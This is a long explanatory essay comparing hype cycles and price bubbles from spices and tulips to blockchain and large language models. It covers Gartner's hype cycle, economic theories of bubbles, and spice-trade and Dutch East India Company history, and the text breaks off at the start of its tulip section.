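# Hype Cycles Around New Technologies, from Spices and Tulips to Blockchain and Large Language Models

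## What is being compared, and the terms needed

A new technology often attracts large promises and heavy investment well before many people use it. When early results disappoint, investors and the public lose interest, and people who bought shares late can lose their savings. Technology analysts call this pattern a hype cycle, while economists who study the prices involved speak of bubbles. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, writers have applied both terms to large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and write replies to requests. The usual earlier examples include spices, tulip bulbs, railways, dot-com companies, blockchain and NFTs.

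### The comparison as people make it

In *The AI hype is just like the blockchain frenzy*, the marketing lecturer Lipnickas (2025) treats AI as a repeat of blockchain. Lipnickas recalls that in 2017 companies added "blockchain" to their names and saw their share prices jump, whether or not they used the technology, and sees the same pattern with AI from 2023 onward. Shares in the media company BuzzFeed more than doubled after it announced that AI would write its quizzes. The payments company Klarna replaced 700 workers with a chatbot, then went back to hiring people when customers grew unhappy. Blockchain ended up with a practical niche in finance, and Lipnickas expects generative AI to find its proper uses too once the excitement fades. In June 2025, Lipnickas thought it was already fading. That judgment looks premature at best, since a year later Fortune (2026) put projected spending on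 AI infrastructure at $800 billion to $1 trillion a year for the next few years.

*Investor skepticism won't end the AI era. It will fix it* (Stringham, 2026) compares AI to the internet instead. Stringham argues that nobody can give a single answer about whether AI costs too much, just as nobody could for the internet in 1996, when some parts of it were far too expensive and others too cheap. Stringham is a consultant who helps companies adopt AI, and so has a financial interest in the conclusion that AI will outlast its investors' doubts.

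What readers expect depends mostly on which predecessor they start from. Those who start from blockchain expect the new technology to end up in a niche, while those who start from the internet expect some painful losses before nearly everyone uses it. Neither writer explains why the other's predecessor would be a worse guide.

Talking Points Memo's *Remember the Metaverse?*, from October 2026, makes the comparison more carefully. It lists cryptocurrency, NFTs and the metaverse (shared virtual worlds, for which Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021) as AI's forerunners, but says outright that language models are real in a way the metaverse never was. On this account, the investors were in a similar position each time. Large technology companies had more money than good places to put it, and wanted a next big thing before they knew what it would be. If that is right, the resemblance is in the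 supply of money, and is little evidence of whether the technology works.

### Seven episodes and three kinds of thing

The items on the usual list are a mix of goods, technologies, and financial assets.

Spices are goods that people wanted for food and medicine. Pepper, cloves and nutmeg fetched high prices in Europe, and from about 1500 Portuguese merchants, followed by Dutch and English ones, sailed to Asia to buy them near the source.

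Tulip bulbs are also goods. Dutch buyers bid up the price of rare varieties from 1634 until the market collapsed in early 1637. But much of the trading was in promises to deliver bulbs that were still in the ground, and such promises behave more like financial assets than like goods.

Parliament approved more than 400 new British railway lines between 1844 and 1846, according to Third Bit's May 2026 essay *A Short History of Fads*. Railways are a technology, but savers took part by buying railway shares, which are financial assets.

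"Dot-com" refers to the companies that set out to do business over the internet in the late 1990s, many of which made no profit. The internet was the technology, and shares in those companies were the asset. Internet share prices peaked in March 2000 and had fallen by more than 75% by the end of that year (Brunnermeier, *Bubbles*, 2008).

Blockchain is a way of keeping records in which many computers hold and check the same list of transactions, so that no bank or other central authority has to. Cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin use it, and around 2017 companies in many other industries announced plans to use it too.

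An NFT, or non-fungible token, is an entry on a blockchain that identifies one particular item, often a digital picture, and records who holds the token. People buy and sell NFTs as assets, though most pay their owners no income. The best-known ones sold for very large sums in 2021.

Large language models are a technology, so investors can buy shares only in the companies that build the models, run them, or supply the chips and buildings.

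These differences matter because "Is AI a bubble?" combines a question about the price of shares in AI companies with a question about whether people will keep using the technology. A person can believe without contradiction that the shares cost too much and that people will use language models for the next fifty years.

A general-purpose technology is one that many industries use and that leads to further inventions. Electricity is the standard example. Electric motors drove factory machines and also made refrigerators and lifts possible. EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) reports a widespread view that AI belongs in this class, along with railways, electric power, cars, personal computers and the internet. Tulips and NFTs do not belong in it. Shareholders can still lose money on general-purpose technologies, as they did in the railway and internet crashes.

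### Fundamental value, bubble and hype

The fundamental value of an asset is the present value of the income that people expect it to pay its owner. "Present value" means that later income counts for less, because money in hand can earn interest: at an interest rate of 5%, $105 a year from now is worth $100 today. If an asset will pay d₁ next year, d₂ the year after and so on, and the interest rate is r, then

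fundamental value = d₁/(1 + r) + d₂/(1 + r)² + d₃/(1 + r)³ + …

A bubble is a period when the price exceeds this sum because buyers expect to resell at a higher price. Brunnermeier splits the price accordingly:

**price = fundamental value + bubble component**

The price is easy to look up, but the first term on the right is hard to determine because it depends on payments that nobody has made yet. Suppose a share will pay $5 next year and the interest rate is 5%. The share is worth $100 if the payment stays at $5 for ever, $125 if it grows by 1% a year, and about $167 if it grows by 2%. If the share trades at $130, someone who expects no growth would calculate a bubble component of $30, while someone who expects 2% growth would consider it underpriced. Their forecasts of long-run growth differ by two percentage points, and no fact available today can settle which is right.

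*Why Bubbles Occur* (2025), an article from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, makes the same point about a house. The income from a house is its rent, and nobody knows what rents on its street will be in 20, 50 or 100 years. A company that sells a new technology is even harder to value, because it has no long record of payments from which to extrapolate.

Economists have tried to get round the problem with statistics, but the results show how hard that is. Brunnermeier describes two well-known 1980s tests for bubbles in share prices. Diba and Grossman checked whether prices had grown more explosively than dividends, and could not reject the hypothesis that there was no bubble. West estimated the value of future dividends in two ways, only one of which a bubble would distort, and found that US data usually did reject that hypothesis. Both tests assume that the return investors demand stays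 constant. If it varies, prices can swing widely without a bubble.

Many people avoid the difficulty in another way, by calling something a bubble only once it has burst. The historian Charles Kindleberger came close to this in 1978 when he defined a bubble as a rapid, unsustainable rise in price that eventually implodes. *Why Bubbles Occur* objects that a price may rise for one good reason and later fall for another, so the fall does not prove that the rise was a mistake. Steep rises also don't always end badly. The article cites a count of 40 large run-ups in US industries, of which 21 led to a fall of at least 40% within two years. Kindleberger's definition has the advantage that anyone can apply it to a price chart, but only after the price has collapsed, so it is useless for judging AI shares in 2026.

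Hype means public claims and expectations about a technology that run ahead of the evidence for them. Claims that later come true still count as hype if the evidence didn't support them when they were made. Hype can occur without a bubble, which concerns the prices people pay. In June 2022, for example, the consultancy McKinsey predicted that the metaverse could be worth $5 trillion by 2030, although many people at the time, as Talking Points Memo recalls, doubted that anyone wanted it. That prediction was hype regardless of Meta's share price. A bubble can also occur without hype, as when house prices form one without any new technology.

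### Gartner's hype cycle

Lipnickas and Stringham both base their arguments on a curve from Gartner, a firm that sells technology research to businesses. Gartner analyst Jackie Fenn introduced it in a 1995 report, *When to Leap on the Hype Cycle*. The chart was popular with clients, and Gartner began publishing it annually. Fenn later called the idea "really an observation we were seeing with technology" (quoted in Marketoonist's *metaverse hype cycle*, 2022). So it began as a rule of thumb among analysts, with no theory or data set behind it.

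Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, describe five stages:

1. **Technology Trigger** (Gartner now says "Innovation Trigger"). A breakthrough, a public demonstration or even a press release draws attention. Usually only laboratory prototypes exist.
2. **Peak of Inflated Expectations.** Start-ups crowd in and the press is enthusiastic. The first products are expensive and awkward: a Bluetooth headset cost $200 in 2002, though Linden and Fenn expected the chip inside to end up costing about $5. Most companies watch and do not buy.
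3. **Trough of Disillusionment.** Some early trials fail in public, the press loses interest, and suppliers merge or close. The survivors go on improving their products.
4. **Slope of Enlightenment.** Second- and third-generation products appear, and users learn what the technology is good for. At the start of this stage often far fewer than 5% of potential users have adopted it.
5. **Plateau of Productivity.** Mainstream adoption takes off, typically once about 30% of the intended users have the technology.

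The horizontal axis shows the technology's maturity or, in later versions, time. Linden and Fenn label the vertical axis "visibility", and Gartner's later charts label it "expectations", but these are different quantities. Visibility is attention, which a researcher can approximate by counting news articles, though scornful articles raise the count as well as favorable ones. Expectations are beliefs about the future. To measure them, a researcher would have to decide whose beliefs count (engineers', investors' or the public's), what the beliefs are about, and by what date they should come true. These groups may have different expectations of the same technology at the same time.

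Gartner's analysts place each technology on the chart by agreement among themselves, without measuring either quantity directly. Linden and Fenn explain that the analysts rely mostly on hype in the early stages, then on maturity, performance and adoption as information about them arrives. The first rise on the chart therefore reflects mostly talk, and the second mostly use. Each technology also has its own vertical scale, so one technology's peak may involve less publicity than another's trough.

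The curve is flexible in other ways. A technology usually takes five to eight years to travel along it, by Linden and Fenn's estimate, but a "fast-track" one takes two to four, and a "long-fuse" one may take two decades. Text messaging skipped the peak and the trough. "Phoenix" technologies go through the cycle repeatedly, and artificial intelligence was already listed as one in 2003. Others become extinct before they reach the plateau. A technology can also occupy two positions at once, as speech recognition did when it was on the slope in call centres and in the trough on desktop computers. Stringham sensibly uses this to argue that chatbots and AI agents need separate assessments.

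These exceptions make the scheme more realistic but also very hard to refute. Linden and Fenn call the pattern of excitement and disillusionment "inevitable" a few pages from their list of technologies that escaped it. Finding out how often technologies complete the full course requires counting cases, which the chart doesn't do. The chart can also mislead readers because its curve always recovers. Someone who uses it to place AI in the trough has already assumed that a recovery will follow.

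### Price, use and profit

Neither axis of Gartner's chart shows a share price or anybody's profit. To compare the episodes fairly, three questions need separate answers.

- Did the price last? This concerns the asset or good that people bought during the excitement.
- Did use last? This concerns adoption: how many people or firms used the thing, how often and for what.
- Did the early investors gain, or did someone else? The someone else may be a later company, a supplier, a customer, or a promoter who collected a fee.

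The table gives the answers in outline.

| Episode | Did the price last? | Did use last? | Who gained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulips, 1634–37 | No, for the rare bulbs | Yes, as a garden flower | Sellers who received payment before February 1637 |
| British railways, 1840s | No, for most shares | Yes | Promoters, lawyers, landowners and later passengers; many shareholders lost |
| Dot-com companies, to 2000 | No, for most shares | Yes, for the internet | Users, a few survivors and later entrants |
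| NFTs, 2021 | No, for most tokens | Little so far | Early sellers and the marketplaces that took fees |
| Large language models, since 2022 | Unsettled | Yes so far | Unsettled |

The railway and dot-com rows each record both a collapse in price and growth in use. Third Bit attributes this to buyers having paid for things that outlived their investment, such as railway track and fibre-optic cable. The people who profited were often not the buyers. A Forkast column from about 2023 names Amazon, eBay and PayPal as dot-com survivors and notes that Google and Facebook rose later, but that hundreds of start-ups vanished for every survivor like eBay.

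The answers also depend on when someone asks. An investor who bought a broad spread of internet shares in March 2000 had lost about three-quarters of the money by December. Buying only Amazon that month led to an even larger loss at first, but two decades later the shares were worth many times their purchase price.

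## Theories of why prices overshoot when a technology is new

Economists have several explanations for why share prices rise so far and then fall when a technology is new. In some, buyers borrow too much or trust their own judgment too much, while in others every investor reasons correctly. In one explanation there is no bubble, because the price equals fundamental value throughout the rise and fall.

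### Credit and distress

Kindleberger's 1978 history of financial crises drew on the work of the economist Hyman Minsky, and both men explained booms through the expansion of credit. A boom begins with a "displacement", an outside event such as an invention that creates a new way to make money. Early investors' gains make the assets look like safe collateral, so banks lend more against them, and the borrowed money pushes prices higher still. People who know nothing about the business then buy because prices are rising. At some point lenders become nervous, perhaps after a bankruptcy or a rise in interest rates, and stop renewing loans. Kindleberger called this stage "distress". Borrowers have to sell assets to repay their loans, which lowers prices and alarms other lenders.

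Minsky sorted borrowers by whether their income covers their debts. Suppose a company borrows $100 million at 8% to build a data centre. If the building earns $20 million a year, the company can pay the interest and clear the loan in about seven years, which Minsky called hedge finance. If it earns $8 million, the company can pay the interest but needs a new loan when the old one falls due, which he called speculative finance. If it earns only $5 million, the company must borrow more to pay the interest, or hope to sell the building for more than it cost. Minsky called this Ponzi finance, though it need not involve fraud. He argued that years of success push borrowers towards Ponzi finance, because lenders who have seen no defaults relax their terms.

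If Kindleberger and Minsky are right, debt should grow faster than borrowers' income before a crash, and the damage afterwards should depend on how much borrowers owe. A boom and crash in which buyers mostly used their own savings would count against the theory. So far the theory fits AI only in part. In *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, a review of whether AI shares are in a bubble, Wang and Chen (2026) found nothing like the household borrowing that comes with housing bubbles. They think the theory will matter more if AI companies start relying on debt or on circular financing, in which a supplier invests in or lends to a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products.

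The theory also isn't specific to technology. The end of a war or a change in banking law can start the same sequence, so the theory is better at explaining how a boom grows and why the crash hurts than why new technologies attract booms so often.

### Installation and deployment

The economist Carlota Perez proposes an explanation in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). She counts five technological revolutions since 1771, from mechanised cotton spinning to computing, and divides each into two periods, each lasting two or three decades.

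During Perez's installation period, financial capital leads, meaning banks and investors who can move their money quickly and want quick gains. They pay for many rival experiments and for more infrastructure than anyone needs yet. Share prices stop reflecting profits, and a crash follows. The crash and the recession after it bring a turning point, when investors become cautious and governments write new rules. In the deployment period, production capital takes over, meaning companies that make and sell things and plan years ahead. They can use the infrastructure cheaply because its first owners have already taken the losses, and the technology spreads through the rest of the economy.

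On this account, prices overshoot because nobody knows early on which designs or companies will win. Established companies have little reason to undermine their own products, so the money for experiments comes from people chasing quick gains.

One objection is that Perez drew the stages after the event, from only five cases with flexible dates. If AI belongs to the computing revolution, which Perez dates from 1971, then a second frenzy has arrived long after the dot-com crash should have ended the installation period. If AI begins a sixth revolution, we are in its installation period and a crash lies ahead. A supporter of the scheme can adopt whichever reading turns out to fit. The finance economists Pástor and Veronesi (2009) raise a related problem in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices*, that researchers choose revolutions they know took place, while investors at the time did not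 know they would.

A defender of Perez can reply that the stages matter less than the mechanism, which historians can check separately. They can use company records to find out whether outside investors paid for the early network while established companies held back, and whether later users got it cheaply after a crash. This is a reasonable defence of Perez as a historian, but it gives up most of the scheme's value for forecasting. Without firm dates, nobody in 2026 can use the scheme to tell whether a crash is two years away or happened in 2000.

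### When optimists set the price

Edward Miller proposed a simpler mechanism in 1977. An investor who thinks a share is too expensive can sell it short, which means borrowing the share, selling it and hoping to buy it back later for less. If short selling is impossible or very costly, pessimists can only avoid owning the shares. Optimists then hold all of them, and the price reflects only the optimists' opinion.

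Scheinkman and Xiong (2004), in *Heterogeneous Beliefs, Speculation and Trading in Financial Markets*, put this into a formula. Investors' estimates of what a share will pay are spread evenly from μ − κ to μ + κ, so μ is the average estimate and κ measures disagreement. Let *a* be the discount that investors would require for bearing the risk if short selling were free. With short selling banned,

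price = μ − a, if κ is no larger than a

price = μ + κ − 2√(κa), if κ is larger than a

Suppose the average estimate stays at $100 and *a* is $5. When estimates run from $95 to $105, the price is $95, and the ban makes no difference. When they run from $80 to $120, the price rises to $100. When they run from $55 to $145, it reaches $115, and only the most optimistic third of investors own the share. New technologies are so hard to value that investors are likely to disagree widely about them, and prices are therefore likely to be high.

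Harrison and Kreps (1978), in *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations*, added the possibility of reselling. In their example, a share pays either $1 or nothing each year, and investors value $1 received a year from now at $0.75 today. Two groups of investors disagree about the chance of a dividend next year. After a year with a dividend, group A sees a 33% chance of another and group B sees a 75% chance. After a year without one, group A sees a 50% chance and group B sees a 33% chance.

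| Last year's dividend | Value to A if held for ever | Value to B if held for ever | Market price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.33 | $1.45 | $1.85 |
| $1 | $1.22 | $1.91 | $2.08 |

In both rows the price is higher than anyone would pay if they had to keep the share. After a year without a dividend, group A buys, planning to sell to group B once a dividend makes B enthusiastic. Group B then buys, planning to sell back to A when the dividends stop. Each group thinks the other is mistaken and pays extra for the chance to profit from the mistake. Harrison and Kreps concluded that such a share has no objective intrinsic value.

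Harrison and Kreps did not explain why the groups disagree. Private information is not enough to explain it, because a rational investor would take an offer to sell as a sign that the seller knows something bad. Scheinkman and Xiong (2002), in *Overconfidence and Speculative Bubbles*, assume instead that everyone sees the same news but each group overrates one source of it. As news arrives, the groups take turns being more optimistic, and the shares change hands each time. Every buyer can resell in turn, so even small differences of opinion can add up to a large bubble.

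This theory also predicts unusually heavy trading during a bubble. In the late 1990s, internet companies never made up more than 6% of the value of the US stock market but accounted for as much as 20% of the money traded. A tax on trading should do little to shrink a bubble. Scheinkman and Xiong estimate that a tax of just over 1% would shrink it by only about a tenth, since owners would trade less often but wait for a bigger gain each time. Prices should also fall when more shares come onto the market. Founders and employees usually have to wait some months after a company lists before they can sell, and Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong, in *Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles*, point out that internet share prices dropped when those waiting periods ended.

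Wider tests of Miller's argument conflict. *Short-Sale Constraints, Differences of Opinion, and Overvaluation* reports that shares were overvalued where wide disagreement and limits on short selling occurred together, and not systematically where only one was present, which is what Miller's argument implies. However, *Divergence of Opinion and Equity Returns* reports that shares on which analysts disagreed more later earned higher returns, whereas overpriced shares should earn lower ones. Its measure of disagreement was meant to exclude analysts' uncertainty. The distinction matters for new technologies because disagreement and uncertainty about them are usually both large.

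This theory would not easily explain a high price for a share that few people trade and anyone can cheaply sell short. It therefore applies better to private AI companies, whose shares outsiders cannot sell short, than to the largest listed ones.

### Rational bubbles

A bubble can exist even if all investors hold the same correct beliefs. A share bought today brings a dividend next year and can then be sold, so

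price today = (expected dividend + expected price next year)/(1 + r)

where r is the return that investors require. Fundamental value satisfies the same equation. Subtracting it from the price leaves a condition on the bubble component, B:

**expected B next year = (1 + r) × B today**

The bubble must grow on average at the required rate of return, because it pays no dividends and growth is investors' only reward for holding it. If it may burst, it has to grow faster than that rate while it lasts. For example, suppose the required return is 10%, the bubble component is $30 and the bubble has a 20% chance of disappearing each year. If it survives the first year, it must grow by 37.5%, to $41.25, because 80% of $41.25 is $33, which is $30 plus 10%. After ten years of such growth it would be about 24 times its original size, but it has only an 11% chance of lasting that long.

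*Modern Approaches to Asset Price Formation*, a survey from the Reserve Bank of Australia, explains that buyers in this situation can be certain that the bubble will burst and still be right to buy, as long as they don't know when. If everyone knew that it would burst on a certain Friday, nobody would pay the inflated price on Thursday, so nobody would pay it on Wednesday, and so on back to the first day.

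The mathematics also rules out much of what people usually mean by a bubble. A rational bubble requires an asset with no known final date, because on the last day there would be nobody to sell to. Diba and Grossman showed that once a rational bubble bursts, it can't start again. If B is zero today, its expected value next year is also zero, and since B can never be negative, it must stay at zero. By the same reasoning, shares that traded at fundamental value before ChatGPT could not have acquired a rational bubble afterwards. Scheinkman and Xiong also object that the theory doesn't explain why trading would increase, because investors who agree about everything have little reason to trade.

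Hirano, Kishi and Toda (2025) connect rational bubbles to new technology in *General-Purpose Technologies and Stock Market Bubbles*. In the simplest version of their model, young people save a fixed share of their income by buying shares from the old, so share prices follow the income of the young. A new technology can make that income, and therefore share prices, grow faster than dividends for a while. Everyone knows that this phase will end and that the bubble will end with it, but not when. Even so, a bubble is the only outcome consistent with the model. In the full version, which includes research and new companies, the result requires investors' risk aversion to be below 1 on the usual scale, whereas Pástor and Veronesi set it at 4. This assumption is the weakest part of the argument.

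### Uncertainty about growth

In *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2004), Pástor and Veronesi answer their own question with "not necessarily". Their argument starts from a standard formula. If a dividend grows at a constant rate g for ever, and g is less than r, the sum of all the discounted dividends comes to

price = next dividend/(r − g)

If a share's next dividend is $1, investors require a 10% return, and they are certain that growth will be 5%, the share is worth 1/(0.10 − 0.05) = $20. If growth is instead equally likely to be 2% or 8%, the share is worth 1/0.08 = $12.50 in the first case and 1/0.02 = $50 in the second, for an average of $31.25. Expected growth is still 5%, but uncertainty has raised the value by more than half, because three extra points of growth add $30 to the price while three fewer take off only $7.50.

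The price can then fall as investors learn the true growth rate. If growth proves to be 2%, the share falls by 60%, from $31.25 to $12.50. The $31.25 was a fair price given what anyone could know at the time, even though the fall looks like a burst bubble on a chart. The price can fall even without bad news. If investors learn that growth will be 5%, the average they had expected, the share falls by 36% because 8% growth is no longer possible.

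Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) applies this to AI and concludes that valuations, meaning ratios such as price to earnings, will fall as the technology's economic importance becomes clearer. If a company's profits triple while that ratio halves, its share price still rises by half.

Pástor and Veronesi's example shows how sensitive the formula is. With a required return of 20%, a price of 50 times the dividend requires growth of 18% if growth is certain, but average growth of only about 13% if it is uncertain with a standard deviation of four points. The growth rates in that example run up to 19.99%, where the formula gives a price more than 7,000 times the dividend. No company can grow at nearly 20% a year for ever. Their full model is more realistic because competition can arrive at any time and wipe out a company's extra profits. They used it to work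 out how uncertain investors would have had to be for prices to be fair on March 10, 2000, the day the Nasdaq peaked. The required uncertainty was high, but it implied daily price swings close to the real ones, so they judged it plausible. They claim only that prices alone do not prove that investors in the late 1990s were less than fully rational.

Uncertainty can justify a high price, but it doesn't explain why prices should rise and then fall, because good and bad news balance out on average. In 2009, Pástor and Veronesi proposed that changes in risk explain the pattern. At first only small companies use a new technology. If it fails, an investor with a diversified portfolio loses little, and so accepts a modest return. Good results then raise expected profits and share prices, but they also make it more likely that the whole economy will adopt the technology, after which a disappointment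 would hurt nearly every company at once. Investors can't protect themselves from that by diversifying, so they demand a higher return. With growth at 5%, raising the required return r from 10% to 12% cuts the $20 share to about $14. Prices rise while the good news about profits outweighs the rise in r, and fall once the rise in r has the larger effect.

So in this model prices fall because the technology is succeeding. That is nearly the opposite of Gartner's trough, where disappointment does the damage.

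Pástor and Veronesi's simulations also show how hindsight can create a pattern. Each new technology starts with only about a 2% chance of large-scale adoption. Across all 50,000 simulated histories, investors earn on average what they expected. Prices rise and then fall on average only in the few histories where the technology is eventually adopted on a large scale, and nobody could have identified those in advance.

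The model implies that new-technology shares should become much more sensitive to the rest of the market before adoption is complete, and the Nasdaq's sensitivity to other US shares did double between 1997 and mid-2002. The size of the crash fits the model less well. In the version that Pástor and Veronesi adjusted to the internet, the market value of new-technology companies on average rises fivefold and then halves, but the Nasdaq fell by 78% from its peak to October 2002. This doesn't refute the model, because individual simulations can be much more volatile than the average.

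Other facts are harder to reconcile with the theory. Scheinkman and Xiong note that in the late 1990s some companies had a lower market value than their stakes in internet subsidiaries. Uncertainty about a subsidiary's growth can't explain that, since the parent's shareholders had a claim on the same growth. The theory also doesn't explain tulip or NFT prices. In its simulations, the share price of a technology that fails only drifts down a little.

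### Are bubbles useful?

If Perez is right, overshooting pays for things that careful investors would not have funded. William Janeway, an economist and venture capitalist, made a similar case in *Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy* (2012). Nobody can calculate the return on a network whose uses don't exist yet, so investors who insist on calculating it never fund the network. Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber argued in *Boom* (2024) that bubbles also help people coordinate. Chip designers, software companies and power suppliers may each be unwilling to invest unless the others do, and shared excitement can get them to start at once.

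Hirano and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a mathematical model. In it, a bubble lets new companies raise more money when they first sell shares, which pays for more research, and the knowledge remains after the bubble ends. They quote Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, who gained from the last such bubble and said in October 2025 that industrial bubbles "could even be good" because society keeps the inventions.

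The economist Baker (2026), in *The AI Bubble*, takes the opposite view, arguing that a bubble means "money is going to the wrong places", much as if central planners had put it into antiquated factories. Baker argues that the harm grows with the bubble, so the sooner it bursts the better. The harm also reaches people who never chose to speculate, through pension funds, index funds and insurers. Krugman (2025), in *Technology Bubbles*, adds that the aftermath is harmful too, noting that Britain went into a nasty recession when railway investment collapsed in the 1840s.

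Both sides can cite the same railway line as evidence, because they disagree about whether someone would have built it without the bubble, perhaps later and more cheaply, and about what else the workers and iron could have produced. The waste is the labour and materials that went into things nobody used. A fall in share prices does not measure this waste, because much of a late buyer's loss is an earlier seller's gain.

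The case for useful bubbles is strongest when the assets last until people find a use for them, as much of the fibre-optic cable laid in the late 1990s did. It is weaker for AI chips, which may be made obsolete by newer ones within a few years, though power lines and buildings last longer. Janeway considered bubbles in shares far less dangerous than those financed by bank lending, for much the same reason that Minsky worried about credit.

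### One price path, several theories

Suppose shares in a new technology rise fivefold and then lose half their value. Kindleberger would look for loans that lenders stopped renewing. Scheinkman and Xiong could attribute the fall to less disagreement among investors, Hirano and colleagues to the end of uneven growth, and Pástor and Veronesi to the technology's success. The price chart fits all of these explanations.

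Statistical tests on prices can report a bubble when there is none. *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated markets with a new technology and no bubble, and a widely used test reported a bubble in at least 93% of them.

Records of debt, trading volume and the cost of short selling can narrow down the possible causes of a boom, but more than one mechanism may be at work. Wang and Chen, citing the economist Eugene Fama, note that every test of whether a price is too high is also a test of the model used to calculate the "right" price, a problem that more data cannot remove. An analyst who finds that AI shares cost twice their fundamental value may have discovered a bubble, or may have chosen the wrong value for r.

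## Merchant and court records: spices and tulips

Historians of spices and tulips have few records of lending or of day-to-day prices. They have long series of spice prices from about a dozen European towns and regions. The tulip records are notaries' contracts, witness statements, a few auction results and a set of comic pamphlets. Historians can answer the main questions about prices from the spice records, but not all of them from the tulip records.

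### Why spices cost so much

Pepper grew mainly on the Malabar coast of south-west India and in Sumatra, and cloves only in the Moluccas, in what is now Indonesia. Merchants shipped them across the Indian Ocean and through the Middle East to ports such as Alexandria, where Venetians bought them. Each stage added freight, tolls and a trader's profit to the price. German merchants then had to cross the Alps to Venice, where the government made them lodge in one building and trade under supervision.

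Europe was too small a customer to have much effect on prices in Asia. *Did Vasco da Gama Matter for European Markets?* (O'Rourke and Williamson, 2005) cites estimates that Europe took at most a quarter of Asia's spices around 1500. The high European price therefore came mostly from the journey and the middlemen. Many people who were not rich bought pepper, so it was not a collector's item. In 1496, four galleys brought about 2 million kilograms of spices from Alexandria to Venice, two-thirds of it pepper.

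Vasco da Gama's first voyage round Africa to India, in 1497–99, was not a commercial success. The second, in 1502–03, brought back 1,700 tons of spices, about as much as Venice imported in a year, and by one estimate, the return was 400%. Such returns were partly a reward for risk. Of the ships that left Portugal for India between 1500 and 1634, 28% sank or disappeared.

### Pepper prices before and after 1503

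In work published between the 1930s and the 1960s, Frederic Lane, a historian of Venice, argued that spice prices had not risen in the century before da Gama, so scarcity could not have motivated the Portuguese voyages. He also argued that the Cape route did not make spices cheaper, and that Venice had already linked Europe's spice markets so well that Portugal had little to add.

Lane relied mostly on Venetian prices in money terms. O'Rourke and Williamson gathered prices from Italy, Spain, the Low Countries, England and central Europe, and divided them by the local price of grain. The adjustment matters because silver from the Americas raised most prices in the sixteenth century. If pepper goes from 10 coins to 15 while grain doubles, a pound of pepper is worth a quarter less grain than before.

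The money price of pepper in Venice fell by 40% between the first and last quarters of the fifteenth century. But from about 1450 its price relative to grain rose in England, Belgium, the Netherlands and Austria, and the Portuguese probably cared more about northern customers than about Venice. The evidence for a rise is weaker over the whole century, with no clear trend in Belgium or Navarre. Rising prices may have encouraged the voyages, but the data cannot show that higher prices caused them.

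The results after 1503, when da Gama's second fleet returned, are much clearer. Money prices of pepper rose in eleven of the thirteen places studied, as Lane had said, but grain-adjusted prices fell in all of them. The average fall was 0.9% a year for pepper and 1.3% for finer spices such as cinnamon and cloves. At those rates, grain-adjusted prices would have fallen by nearly 60% for pepper and about 70% for the finer spices by 1600. Grain prices are an imperfect measure of inflation, but broader price indices for Belgium and England gave much the same result.

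A loss of taste for spices is unlikely to explain why prices fell, because Europeans were importing more of them. Pepper imports rose by 27% over the sixteenth century, and imports of fine spices from the Moluccas grew about sixfold between 1500 and 1620. French cooks did turn away from heavy spicing in the seventeenth century, but prices had been falling for generations by then.

European markets also became better connected. The correlation between Dutch and Austrian pepper prices rose from 0.09 before 1503 to 0.63 afterwards, where 1 means they moved perfectly together. Ginger was an exception that O'Rourke and Williamson could not explain.

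The records do contain one sharp boom and fall, long before da Gama. English pepper prices rose eightfold between 1410 and 1411 and returned to their old level only after 1427. Other spices jumped too, while grain did not. O'Rourke and Williamson suspect that Chinese fleets under Admiral Zheng He, then active in the Indian Ocean, diverted supplies to China, though they admit their only evidence is that the dates coincide. Some merchants may also have hoarded pepper, but a shortage alone can explain the spike. After 1503, cheaper transport and competition gradually lowered prices over a century, and the records show no comparable crash.

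### Who kept the savings

O'Rourke and Williamson use a standard monopoly model to work out who gained from the Cape route. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Europeans will buy Q units of pepper at a price of 100 − Q. Pepper costs 10 in Asia and another 50 to carry through the Middle East.

| Sellers | Cost per unit | Price in Europe | Units sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venice alone | 60 | 80 | 20 | 400 |
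| Portugal alone, carriage now 30 | 40 | 70 | 30 | 900 |
| Both, each by its own route | 40 and 60 | about 67 | about 33 | Portugal 711, Venice 44 |

In this model, a Portuguese monopoly would have passed on only half of the saving in transport costs to buyers. Competition from Venice lowers the price further, even though Venice's costs have not changed. Venice won back a large share of the trade after about 1550. In the model, that recovery helps explain why prices kept falling, whereas earlier historians took it as a sign that the Cape route had changed little.

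### The Dutch East India Company

Dutch merchants began sailing to Asia for spices in 1595. They usually set up a company for a single voyage, sold the cargo, shared out the money and closed the company. Rival companies soon bid against one another in Asia and undercut one another at home. In March 1602 the States General, the assembly of the Dutch provinces, merged them into one East India Company and gave it a monopoly of Dutch trade east of the Cape of Good Hope.

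Investors put in about 6.4 million guilders. Under the charter, they were supposed to be able to withdraw their money after ten years, but in 1612 the company kept it, so shareholders who wanted cash had to find a buyer for their shares. The company could therefore spend the capital on ships and forts that took decades to earn back their cost. Joint ownership also spread the risk. At the Portuguese loss rate, a merchant with all his money in one ship had a 28% chance of losing everything, while a merchant who owned a tenth of each of ten ships had almost no chance of it unless one storm sank the whole fleet.

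Writers on the company often estimate that it paid an average annual dividend of about 18% of its original capital over almost two centuries. Investors earned that return if they had paid the issue price of 100. By the 1640s the shares cost between four and five times as much, and a buyer at 450 who received 18 guilders a year earned 4%. The early investors had already taken most of the gain. The Dutch state took over the company, by then deep in debt, in the 1790s.

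Part of the profit came from force. In 1621 the company's soldiers killed, enslaved or drove out most of the people of the Banda Islands to control nutmeg. The Dutch also gained control of cloves and kept their price high, while competition with the English made pepper cheaper still.

Trading in the shares brought early complaints about speculators. *Tulipmania* (Garber, 1989) records that attempts to drive down the company's share price led the authorities in 1610 to ban people from selling shares they did not own. The authorities repeated the ban in 1621, 1630 and 1636, and allowed buyers to back out of such contracts.

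### How a bulb becomes valuable

A tulip takes seven to twelve years to flower from seed. A mature bulb also produces buds, called offsets, which grow into copies of it and can flower within one to three years. A healthy stock of bulbs grows by at most 100% to 150% a year.

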